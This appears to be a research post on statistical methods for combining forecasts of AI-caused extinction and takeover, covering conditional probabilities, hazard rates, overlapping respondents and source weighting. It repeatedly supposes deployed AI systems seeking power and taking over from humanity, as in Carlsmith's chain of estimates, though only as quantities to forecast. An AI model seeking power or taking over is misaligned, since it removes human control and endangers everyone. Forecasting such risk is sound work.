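So the borrowed factor matters about as much as anything the forecasters said. The lower value has some support from a participant in the project with sceptics, who put the probability of doom at 20–30% but the probability of literal extinction at under 5%, less than a quarter as high. The Redwood Research post is, by its own description, low-effort and highly speculative, and it suggests that putting extinction given takeover at 10% rather than 90% shouldn't change people's actions much. That may be right about actions, but here the extinction estimate would be 2.5% with the lower figure and 22.5% with the higher.

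Both results also differ slightly from the probability of extinction by 2100. Greenblatt's 25% covers deaths up to 300 years after the takeover, so it counts some extinctions that would come after 2100. Including extinction without takeover would raise the results, but neither source gives a number for it.

### Removing conditions

A conditional forecast says how likely the event is if something else happens first. To remove the condition, multiply by the chance that it holds, then add whatever risk remains if it doesn't:

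$$P(E) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(E \mid \text{not } A)$$

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is built out of such multiplications. It gives a 65% chance that building AI capable of strategic planning becomes possible and affordable by 2070, and 80% that people then have strong incentives to build and deploy it. There is a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would seek power, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems then do so in ways that cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Together they give

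$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 13.5\%$$

Carlsmith's estimates give a roughly 14% chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage. His 5% for existential catastrophe therefore implies about a 37% chance that the remaining steps follow if it does. Hadshar lists the 14% beside forecasts that AI will kill over a tenth of humanity, but a trillion dollars is only about 1% of the world's yearly output, and an AI could do that much damage without killing anyone.

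Samotsvety's 38% for existential catastrophe is conditional on AGI by 2070. The group's members put the chance of AGI at 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100, but gave no figure for 2070. Multiplying 38% by the 32% figure gives 12%, which is too low because it leaves out AGI arriving from 2043 to 2070. Multiplying by 73% gives 28%, which is too high unless AGI after 2070 would be just as dangerous. If the chance of AGI rises in a straight line between the two dates, it reaches 52% by 2070, and the chance of catastrophe is about 20%. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI instead gives 56% and 21%, so the choice between these assumptions hardly changes the result.

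The answer is close to the group's separate 25% for takeover by 2100. That figure is itself conditional on no other catastrophe coming first, but removing the condition changes little. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of any catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 9%. Even if every such catastrophe struck before advanced AI arrived, the 25% would fall only to about 23%.

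As a check, one can sometimes divide an unconditional estimate by a conditional one to get the implied probability of the condition. Among the superforecasters who took the XPT's follow-up survey, the median estimate was 0.225% for AI extinction and 1% for extinction given AGI by 2070. If AI extinction can't happen without AGI by 2070, these imply a 22.5% chance of AGI by then. For the AI experts, whose medians were 2% and 6%, the implied chance is 33%. Allowing for AI extinction without AGI by 2070 would lower both implied chances. But the 1% and 6% also include extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, and excluding those would raise the implied chances.

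The exact wording of the condition can also change an estimate. When the follow-up replaced AGI with "transformative AI", defined by a year in which the world economy grows to more than 15% above its previous peak, the experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' stayed at 1%.

AI Impacts' question about extremely bad outcomes is harder to convert because people disagree about when its condition will hold, and some of that disagreement comes from the phrasing. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, but every job only by 2116. The chance of such machines by 2100 is therefore above 50% under the "task" phrasing and below 50% under the "job" phrasing. Multiplying by the 5% for an extremely bad outcome would give more than 2.5% for tasks and less than 2.5% for jobs, although both phrasings arguably describe the same technology.

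Grace and colleagues also varied the direction of the timing question. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. The first format produced a 50% date 17 years away and the second a date 34 years away. The team doesn't know which is more accurate and weights them equally. (None of this affects the original 5%, which simply assumes that the machines exist.)

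### Constant hazard, and where it fails

Deadlines need a different conversion. The usual one assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of the event in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet, never changes. A probability *p* over *T* years then gives

$$h = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

and the probability over a different period *T′* is $1 - e^{-hT'}$.

Spreading the risk evenly over time introduces little error when the deadlines are close together. AI Impacts' 5% over 100 years, counted from 2023, becomes 3.9% by 2100. If all the danger is in the first few decades, the estimate for 2100 should stay at 5%, which is only 1.1 percentage points higher.

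The XPT's forecasts are a much harder test because they cover three dates. The average hazard between two dates is

$$h_{1,2} = \frac{\ln(1-p_1) - \ln(1-p_2)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

and the medians for AI extinction, starting from the end of 2022, give these yearly rates:

| Period | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.0025% | 0.0000125% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.054% | 0.0015% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.039% | 0.0070% |

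The hazard is far from constant in either column. The experts' hazard rises more than twentyfold after 2030 and then falls by over a quarter. The superforecasters' rises about 120-fold and then nearly fivefold. Extending the experts' 2030 figure to 2100 at a constant rate gives 0.2%, but they answered 3%. Doing the same for the superforecasters gives 0.001%, but they answered 0.38%, almost 400 times as much.

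When it starts from 2050 instead, the method gives 3.0% for the experts, which matches their own forecast only by coincidence. Their low hazard before 2030 and their high hazard between 2030 and 2050 happen to average out to the rate they expect after 2050. For the superforecasters it gives 0.08%, which is still more than four times too low.

The follow-up survey extends the comparison to 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, while the experts' rose from 6% to only 7%. If the yearly risk were constant from 2070 onwards, 1% by 2100 would become about 4% by 2200, and 6% would become 23%. If it were constant from 2023, the figures for 2200 would be 2% and 13%. So the superforecasters answered roughly as if the risk would continue at a steady rate, while the experts seem to have thought that humanity would be fairly safe if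 it survived the first few decades.

I would be careful about applying that last sentence to any single expert, and about reading a hazard curve off group medians.

The median forecast for 2030 may come from a different person than the median forecast for 2100. Suppose three people forecast extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The first expects any danger to come before 2030 and answers 3% for all three dates. The second expects it between 2030 and 2050 and answers 0%, 5% and 5%. The third expects it after 2050 and answers 0%, 0% and 10%. The medians are 0%, 3% and 5%, which suggests that the risk is spread across 2030–2050 and 2050–2100, but none of the three believes that. One XPT participant also recalled individual forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

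### A decade stretched to 2100

Assuming a constant hazard distorts short-range estimates the most. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed that they believe AI could kill all humans. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) quotes Hubinger's own estimate as ">10% within the next decade".

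Taking the 10% at face value, the hazard is about 1.05% a year, and by 2100 the risk reaches

$$1 - 0.9^{7.4} \approx 54\%$$

Hubinger need not accept anything like that. In the same post he called the risk from present models low and said he worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. That describes one dangerous period, after which people have either kept control or lost it. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving by 2036 and is certain to arrive by 2100. If the risk is the same whenever it arrives, a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 implies a one-in-seven chance of extinction given superintelligence, so the chance of extinction by 2100 is 14%. If all the danger falls before 2036, the chance by 2100 is still 10%.

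Under constant hazard, a small error in the deadline produces a large error in the converted probability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes the warnings as being about "this decade", which fits Coxon's post but not Hubinger's. If a reader took Hubinger's 10% to apply by the end of 2030, the same formula would give 84% by 2100. The event is just as easy to mismatch. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher quoted by Axios, referred to extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which is broader than Hubinger's killing of all humans. Hubinger's "over 10%" is also a lower limit, so entering it in a pool as 10% probably understates Hubinger's estimate.

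### When the wording moves the number

Even a perfect conversion from one event or deadline to another assumes that people asked the second question directly would have given the converted answer, and there is evidence that they wouldn't. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, for example, respondents gave a higher median for catastrophe through losing control of AI than for the broader event that includes it. Different random subsets of researchers answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers.

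Chance could explain some of this difference. The shares answering at least 10% were only four points apart, and with this many answers, sampling alone could produce a gap of nearly five. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 3.2-point difference between the means, because it would seldom produce a gap of more than 2.3 points if the answers were about as spread out as the Summit's. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong probably made the outcome seem more likely.

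The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it put the XPT's questions to 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten example probabilities, such as 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, a 600,000-fold drop for AI.

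The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which change mattered. One commenter blamed percentages, because people who think something is extremely unlikely still tend to write a whole number. Another suspected the examples and proposed repeating the test with more common events, such as a one-in-six roll of a die. The lower answers aren't obviously better, because the XPT participants' estimate of 0.004% for natural causes alone is about 600 times higher than the public's 1 in 15 million for all causes.

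The XPT didn't test experts or superforecasters with the other format. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker in both groups, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That sounds right, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be a factor of 600.

### Making forecasts consistent

Joel Predd, Daniel Osherson and colleagues developed coherent approximation, a method for forecasts that contradict one another. It looks for the set of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability and is as close as possible to the original forecasts, usually by minimising the sum of the squared changes.

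Suppose one source gives 3% for AI extinction by 2100 and another gives 1% for extinction from any cause. Call the adjusted figures *x* and *y*. The method minimises

$$(x-3)^2 + (y-1)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le y$$

The solution is 2% for both forecasts. Moving only one would also make them consistent, but the total squared change would be 4 instead of 2.

The adjusted pair has a better combined Brier score whatever happens:

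| Outcome | Original forecasts | Adjusted forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Extinction from another cause | 0.9810 | 0.9608 |
| Extinction from AI | 1.9210 | 1.9208 |

This is a general property of the method with squared changes. It is a strong argument for the method because it doesn't depend on knowing who is right. But the improvement can be tiny, and the adjusted figures can still be badly wrong.

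Choosing a distance measure amounts to choosing a pooling rule, so the earlier dispute applies here too. Minimizing squared changes in probability gives the arithmetic mean, 2%, while minimizing squared changes in log odds would give the geometric mean of odds, about 1.7%. If the two estimates were 3% and 0.0001%, the results would be 1.5% and about 0.02%, respectively. The 2% result also implies that only AI could cause extinction, contrary to both sources. An analyst could add a minimum probability for other causes, but would need a source for that figure.

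Coherent approximation suits a single person or platform whose answers are inconsistent, such as Metaculus with its separate questions on extinction and near-extinction. When different groups' forecasts are inconsistent, the groups may disagree, but the method compromises between them as though the inconsistency were a mistake. It also leaves consistent forecasts unchanged. A 25% chance of takeover and a 0.38% chance of AI extinction don't violate the laws of probability, so the method would change neither, even if the forecasters disagree completely about what happens after a takeover.

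## Respondents and evidence counted twice

Two estimates for the same event by the same date may not be independent, because they can share respondents or rely on the same evidence. Shared respondents are easy to correct for once somebody has counted them, but shared evidence probably matters more, and nobody knows how to count it.

### People who answer twice

The clearest overlap is between two Forecasting Research Institute projects. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that all 11 sceptics in the later project came from the XPT, where they had put AI extinction below 1% and stood out for their explanations. A pool that includes the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the sceptics' 0.12% therefore counts nine superforecasters twice. The organisers also chose the sceptics for their low answers, so their 0.12% was very unlikely to be high. An outsider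 can't remove the nine from the tournament's data, because Rosenberg and colleagues identify participants only by aliases.

A simple model shows how much such overlap matters. Suppose people's answers vary independently around a common average, and anyone who answers twice gives the same answer both times. Two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people have *m* members in common. If σ² is the variance of individual answers, only the shared members contribute to the covariance of the two group averages, which is *m*σ²/(*n*₁*n*₂). Dividing by the standard deviations of the averages, σ/√*n*₁ and σ/√*n*₂, gives their correlation:

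$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

If a forecasting team of 13 and a tournament group of 88 had five people in common, the correlation between their averages would be 5/√(13 × 88), or about 0.15, where 0 means that the averages vary independently and 1 that they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation is highest when everyone in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one, and it then equals the square root of the smaller group's size divided by the larger's. Shared members alone therefore can't make a small team's average strongly correlated with a big crowd's.

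| Sources | People in both | Correlation from overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11) and XPT superforecasters (88) | 9 | 0.29 |
| Samotsvety in 2022 (11) and in 2024 (7) | 4 | 0.46 |
| AI Impacts 2023: long-run outcomes (2,704) and 100-year question (655) | At most 655 | At most 0.49 |
| AI Impacts: 2022 wave (738) and 2023 wave (2,778) | Unknown, at most 738 | At most 0.52 |
| Samotsvety in 2022 (11) and Metaculus on extinction (about 1,800) | Unknown, at most 11 | At most 0.08 |

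These correlations are rough. The formula overstates the correlation when people change their minds between surveys or answer about a different event. The 0.29 is also doubtful because the shared members were not a random sample of the superforecasters. On Metaculus, the correlation could be higher than 0.08 because the newest 58 or so forecasts carry half the weight, so a few Samotsvety members who had updated recently would have more than a proportional share of it.

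The third row is easy to miss. Entering AI Impacts' 5% for an extremely bad outcome and its 5% for extinction within 100 years as two sources would count many of the same people twice. The three extinction questions had no respondents in common.

Some people answered both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but nobody outside the survey team can count them. An author who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and at any of the six venues in 2022 could have received both surveys. Grace and colleagues remark that "many researchers" had taken their earlier surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the separate one in 2019, to track the same people over time. The 2019 team had also gone back to people from 2016. The 5% medians for an extremely bad outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023 are therefore not three independent findings.

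The 2022 page thanks many respondents by name, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has no such list, and both datasets are anonymous, so the overlap figures here are guesses. If half of the 738 people from 2022 were eligible again and 15% of those replied, about 55 people answered both surveys and the correlation is 0.04. If half of those eligible replied, because people who answer one survey tend to answer the next, about 185 people answered both and the correlation is 0.13.

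Samotsvety thanks ten people by name for their 2022 forecasts. Some of them could also have taken part in the XPT, since Samotsvety's members include a few superforecasters and the tournament was still running when they answered, but this can't be checked without a list of XPT participants. One of the ten, Molly Hickman, is a co-author of the XPT study by Karger and colleagues, so the groups have at least some contact. LEAP's 60 superforecasters may well include XPT veterans, since the same institute runs both. That overlap would not affect LEAP's estimates for mass death by 2100, which come from its experts.

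All these correlations concern only sampling error, which comes from who happened to answer. In a survey of hundreds or thousands of people, that is a small part of the possible error. Two teams could survey entirely different researchers and get equally wrong answers because the researchers had all read the same things.

### The same arguments in different heads

The background material for XPT participants listed seven earlier estimates for AI. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, 0.05% and "0 to 10%". A commenter on the results suspected that seeing these numbers had anchored the AI experts, pulling their own answers towards 5%. Anchoring can have large effects, and it may explain much of the 600,000-fold drop in the public's estimate when the institute changed the examples and the format.

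The superforecasters' answers count against a simple version of this theory, because their median started at only 0.5% even though they had the same material. The AI experts' median started close to the supposed anchor but had halved by the end. Their individual answers also ranged too widely for a single number to have strongly influenced all of them.

The commenter explained the difference by saying that superforecasters are better at resisting such biases and had noticed that most of the estimates came from effective altruists. The commenter may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if whichever group ends up near 5% is taken to have been influenced by the list. Many of the experts also moved in the same circles as the people who had made the earlier estimates, and may have reached similar numbers for the same reasons rather than because they saw the list. To distinguish between these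 explanations, the organisers would have had to withhold the list from a random half of each group.

Any anchoring may even have lowered the estimates. One participant, who put the probability of AI extinction at 22%, thought that others had treated Toby Ord's 10% and Joe Carlsmith's similar figure as the alarmist end of the range and hadn't wanted to sound crazier than that.

People can also borrow a method and leave the number behind. Another participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had reused Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities with inputs of their own, and speculated that such chains tend to produce answers around 5%. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Someone who splits the path to catastrophe into six steps, can't picture any of them clearly and gives each about 60% will end up with

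$$0.6^6 \approx 4.7\%$$

The XPT's question documents cited Carlsmith's report, Samotsvety discussed it over several weeks, and Grace and colleagues thank Carlsmith, among others, for help with their surveys. The studies also cite one another. Grace and colleagues call their results "broadly in line" with previous expert surveys and include the XPT as an example. The XPT's participants had themselves been reading about expert surveys.

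People can read the same material and still disagree. The sceptics in the institute's later project read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century could be the most important in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk, but the group's median estimate hardly moved. Shared reading makes two people's errors similar only if it persuades both, or if both reject it for the same bad reason.

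News is another shared source. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six gave much the same reason: governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Anyone else forecasting that spring had access to the same news. If these three overestimated how much this attention would reduce the risk, others probably did too.

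Some respondents also use one another's views as evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both camps, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. They think this is probably sensible, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, something important may have come to light. But it means 11 answers from one camp contain less information than 11 independent judgements.

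Better-informed forecasters are often less independent. Eli Lifland, who ran Samotsvety's survey, gives little weight to Metaculus on AI, partly because he guesses that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters have done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report. That is a fair reason to doubt their care, but it also makes Metaculus one of the few sources that probably doesn't depend heavily on the report. If the report is mistaken, forecasts from users who haven't read it could be more useful.

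### How many sources there really are

*Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how to combine expert opinions that depend on shared information. In the earlier coin example, two experts each saw a different toss land heads and put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The best combined answer was 3/4. If both had watched the same toss, they would have had only one piece of evidence between them, and the best combined answer would have been 2/3.

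Suppose nobody knows whether they watched one toss or two, and the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Both experts would see heads half the time if they watched one toss, but only a third of the time if they watched two. Their agreement therefore raises the chance that they watched the same toss to 60%, and the best combined answer is

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 70\%$$

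Estimates can agree because they are accurate or because some were copied from others. Four estimates of exactly 5% should raise more suspicion of copying than four scattered between 3% and 8%.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". In the simplest case, *k* sources are equally good, each with error variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then

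$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)r]}{k}$$

The average of *n* independent sources would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 2 sources | 6 sources | 12 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
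| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Six sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones. A seventh would add only 0.04 of an independent source, and even doubling the number of sources would add very little. A new source with a correlation of only 0.1 to the others would add far more than another survey of the same community. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines the related question of how much one more correlated expert contributes.

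The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and nobody knows the true correlation between two sources' errors on AI extinction. Measuring it would require many similar questions with known answers. Correlations calculated from respondent overlap don't help much, because they leave out shared evidence.

### What false independence does to a pool

If all the sources are equally good and equally correlated, no reweighting improves on their plain average, so allowing for the correlation doesn't change the combined figure, only how far to trust it. Suppose six headline figures pool to 3% by the geometric mean of odds, and their log odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 (so a typical source's odds differ from the pool's by a factor of about 4.5). Treating the six as independent gives the average log odds a standard error of 1.5/√6, or 0.61, and the pooled figure a 95% range from about 0.9% to 9%.

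The range is too narrow if the sources share errors, because a shared error moves them all together and never shows up as disagreement. On average, the variance observed between sources is only σ²(1 − *r*). The correct standard error is larger than the apparent one by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{1-r}}$$

which is 2.6 for six sources with a correlation of 0.5. The range then runs from about 0.1% to 43%. Both calculations are approximate with so few sources, but a reader shown 3% with the first range would come away with a quite different idea of what is known than a reader shown the second.

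Independence also seems to justify extremizing (pushing the pooled estimate away from 50%), because when several people reach the same conclusion from separate evidence, their combined evidence is stronger than what any one of them has seen. For AI extinction, extremizing can change the pooled estimate far more than the overlap itself does. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 turns 3% into 0.5%, and doubling them turns it into 0.1%.

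Even if the evidence were separate, 50% might be the wrong point to push the pooled estimate away from. Suppose two sources both started from 0.1%, because species rarely die out in any given century, and separate evidence raised each of them to 3%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 31, so together they would raise 0.1% to about 49%. If both sources had started from 50%, the combined estimate would be about 0.1%. If they had relied on the same evidence, it would stay at 3%. So the same two estimates could combine to 0.1%, 3% or 49%, depending on where the sources started and what evidence they shared. Without that information, an analyst has no good reason to push the pooled estimate in either direction.

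### Remedies and what they cost

The crudest remedy is to drop the duplicates. An analyst could leave out the project with sceptics and concerned participants because the XPT already covers half of it. That would discard the concerned group, along with the answers of people who had spent a median of 80 hours on the question. Dropping only the sceptics would be worse, since the concerned group's 20% would then enter the pool without the sceptics' estimate. Removing the nine superforecasters from the XPT would keep everything else, but only the institute can do it. It would probably make little difference, because removing nine of the 88 answers can move the median by at most five places in the ranking.

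Keeping only the latest wave of a repeated survey works well for AI Impacts. On the question about AI advances with no deadline, the 2022 wave had 149 answers and the 2023 wave had 1,321, so a pool loses very little by leaving out the earlier waves. They are still useful for measuring change, because when the same people answer twice, a shift in their average can't come from a change in who replied. Keeping only the latest figure works badly for Samotsvety, because its later figure concerns a million deaths within a year, which is even harder to convert into a chance of extinction than its earlier estimate of AI takeover.

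Grouping keeps all the sources but pools related ones first, so that each group contributes a single figure to the combined estimate. This can change the result when the related sources' estimates are mostly higher or mostly lower than the rest. Suppose four sources that draw on the same few reports give 5%, and two teams of forecasters unrelated to them give 0.4%. The geometric mean of odds for all six is 2.2%. If the four sources count as one group and the two teams as another, it is 1.4%.

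Deciding which sources are related is difficult. The XPT, LEAP and the project with sceptics have the same organiser, but the superforecasters and the concerned participants disagree more than almost any other two groups. Samotsvety could be grouped with the superforecasters because of how it chose its members, or with the safety specialists because of what its members had read. Grouping the sources also doesn't settle how much weight each group should get.

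When the only link between two sources is shared respondents, meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of separate studies) offers a more exact method. Genetics teams face this problem when several studies compare patients with the same healthy volunteers. They work out the correlation between the studies' results from the number of shared people, then choose the weights that give the combined result the smallest variance. For two group averages under the simple model above, the weights come out proportional to

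$$n_1 - m \quad \text{and} \quad n_2 - m$$

so each group gets credit only for the members it doesn't share.

In the hypothetical case of groups of 13 and 88 people with five members in common, the weights are 8/91 and 83/91, or 9% and 91%. Ignoring the overlap would give 13% and 87%. The corrected average is as precise as one from 93 separate people. That is below the total of 101, which counts the shared members twice, and slightly below the 96 different people who answered, because the five shared members' answers can't be worked out from the two averages. An analyst needs *m* to use this method, and anonymity usually hides it. The organisers could publish *m* without naming anyone.

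For shared evidence there is nothing to count, so the analyst has to guess the correlation. The same principle of minimising the variance then gives covariance weights. For two sources A and B with error standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the weight on B is

$$w_B = \frac{\sigma_A^2 - r\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

and A gets the rest. If B is the less accurate source, its weight turns negative as soon as *r* exceeds σ_A/σ_B.

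Suppose source A reports 3%, source B reports 20%, and B's errors in log odds are twice as large as A's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, B gets a weight of −1/3 and A gets 4/3. Pooling the log odds then gives 1.5%, which is lower than either source. This happens because B's errors tend to be in the same direction as A's but larger, so when B is far above A, the most likely explanation is that both are too high. If the correlation is 0.4, B gets a weight of 6% and the pooled estimate is 3.4%. The estimate therefore falls by more than half if the analyst guesses a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

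*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also found its combined result "quite sensitive" to the dependence between sources. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) describes experiments in which people's judgments of correlations improved somewhat with training, with experience of the quantities involved, and with averaging the answers from several ways of asking. But nobody has experience of how forecasters' errors about human extinction vary together. Negative weights would also be hard to defend to the people whose answers they reverse.

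## One vote per source or weight by size

Covariance weighting requires a correlation that nobody has measured, but two simpler schemes require only counts. An equal vote gives every source the same weight, while a size weight is proportional to the number of respondents. AI Impacts' question with a 100-year deadline has 655 answers and Samotsvety's takeover forecast has 11, so weighting by size gives the AI Impacts result about 60 times as much weight as Samotsvety's.

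### The case for size

If each source gets one vote, one member of Samotsvety has as much influence as 60 AI researchers. It's hard to believe that anyone knows 60 times as much about human extinction as a person who builds AI for a living. Weighting sources by size avoids this by counting every person once. Leo Gao's rule for settling a bet on Manifold used size weights.

The statistical argument for weighting by size is that chance affects a large group's average less. Suppose the log odds of individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, so that a typical person's odds differ from the group's by a factor of about 12. The Summit's answers were closer together than this, and the superforecasters' were much further apart. The average for a group of *n* people then has a standard error of 2.5/√*n*. Chance differences in who takes part can easily put the group's odds off by a factor of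 almost four with 13 people, but seldom by more than 17% with 1,000.

When several studies estimate the same quantity, meta-analysts usually weight each by the inverse of its sampling variance, as *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* explains. Here that variance is *s*²/*n*, where *s*² is the variance of individual answers and *n* is the number of respondents. If *s*² is the same in every study, the best weights are therefore the numbers of respondents.

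Crowds also have a decent record on questions that have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast of XPT participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's on the tournament's resolved questions.

### Swamping and shared bias

Weighting by size can leave the smaller sources with almost no influence. If a pool contains the 655 researchers from AI Impacts' survey, the XPT's 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, and Samotsvety's 11 members, the survey gets 84% of the weight. Adding Metaculus' extinction question, with about 1,800 forecasters, gives the platform 70% of the weight and cuts the survey's share to 25%.

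The right number for Metaculus may not be 1,800, because the site's own figure gives recent forecasts far more weight. The standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 160 people. Using that number would reduce the platform's share from 70% to 17%.

Weighting sources by their number of respondents also leaves out how much work each respondent did. If AI Impacts' 655 respondents spent a minute each on the question, they spent about 11 hours in total. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project spent 80 hours.

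The more serious objection is that asking more people doesn't remove a bias they share. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among American adults with official counts. By May 2021, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week overestimated the share with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people was 14 points too high. The third survey was off by about 4 points, with only about 1,000 respondents from a panel that a polling firm had recruited by sampling postal addresses.

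Their formula for the error is

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

where *N* is the size of the population, *n* the number who answered, σ the standard deviation of the true answers and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With 255 million adults and σ close to 0.5, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to produce the Facebook survey's 17-point error. In April 2021, its 250,000 weekly answers were worth fewer than ten from a simple random sample.

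The same thing could happen in a survey about extinction. Suppose worried researchers reply more often, and the survey's pooled odds come out twice as high as the whole field's. The bias in log odds is then ln 2, or 0.69. With a standard deviation of 2.5 between individuals, a biased survey of *n* people is worth

$$\frac{6.25}{6.25/n + 0.69^2}$$

people chosen at random. For 655 respondents that is about 13, and it can't rise above 13 however many more reply. Nobody has shown that AI Impacts' survey has a bias of this size, but with 85% of the people contacted not responding, nobody can rule it out either.

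*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the vaccine study, agrees that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy. But it objects that no single number can measure a survey's suitability for every purpose, and that a biased survey may still be good for tracking trends. That would be true if the bias were constant, but Bradley and colleagues found that the errors grew over the months. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

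These results are a good reason to distrust size weights, but they don't show that small sources are better. The panel of 1,000 did well because of how the firm recruited it, and a forecasting team that grew by invitation doesn't have that advantage.

### Eight people, seven answers

The effect of the weights also depends on the pooling rule. Suppose five respondents in source A answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and three in source B answer 20%, 30% and 40%. The source medians are 3% and 30%.

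| Rule | Equal vote, using medians | Size weight, using medians | All eight people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16.5% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Median | 16.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.3% | 7.7% | 7.0% |

Giving each source one vote and averaging their medians produces 16.5%, almost four times the median of all eight people. Weighting by size doesn't reliably fix this. The weighted median of the two sources' medians is 3%, because source A has most of the people, but that is lower than the median of all eight.

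The size-weighted mean of the medians equals the mean of all eight answers, 13.1%, only because each source's median happens to equal its mean. If the respondent who said 40% had said 70%, source B's median would still be 30% and the size-weighted mean of the medians would still be 13.1%, but the mean of all eight answers would rise to 16.9%. With the figures that sources usually publish, only a size-weighted mean of means is sure to match the result of pooling the individual answers. (A size-weighted average of each source's mean log odds would do the same for the geometric rule, but hardly anyone publishes mean log odds.) So anyone who wants each respondent to count once has to use means and accept the influence that means give to a few very high answers.

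### Random-effects weights

Meta-analysis has a standard compromise for studies that differ by more than chance. A random-effects model treats each source as having an underlying average of its own and lets those averages vary around a common centre. As *Estimation in meta‐analyses of mean difference and standardized mean difference* sets out, the weight is then one over the sum of two variances. For a source with *n* respondents,

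$$w = \frac{1}{s^2/n + t^2}$$

where *s*² is the variance between people within a source and *t*² the variance between the sources' underlying averages. More respondents shrink the first term but do nothing to the second, so no source can have a weight above 1/*t*².

With *s*² = 6.25 in log odds, the weight of a source with 1,000 people relative to one with 13 depends on *t*² as follows:

| Variance between sources, *t*² | Weight of 1,000 people relative to 13 |
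|---|---|
| 0 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 1.14 |

If the sources differ only by chance, the formula weights them purely by size. A *t*² of 3.5 means that a typical source's odds differ from the centre by a factor of about 6.5, which is not much for published estimates of AI extinction. With that *t*², the source with a thousand people gets only 1.14 times the weight of the source with 13. When sources disagree this much, the main uncertainty is about which kind of source to believe, and interviewing more people of the same kind does little to reduce it.

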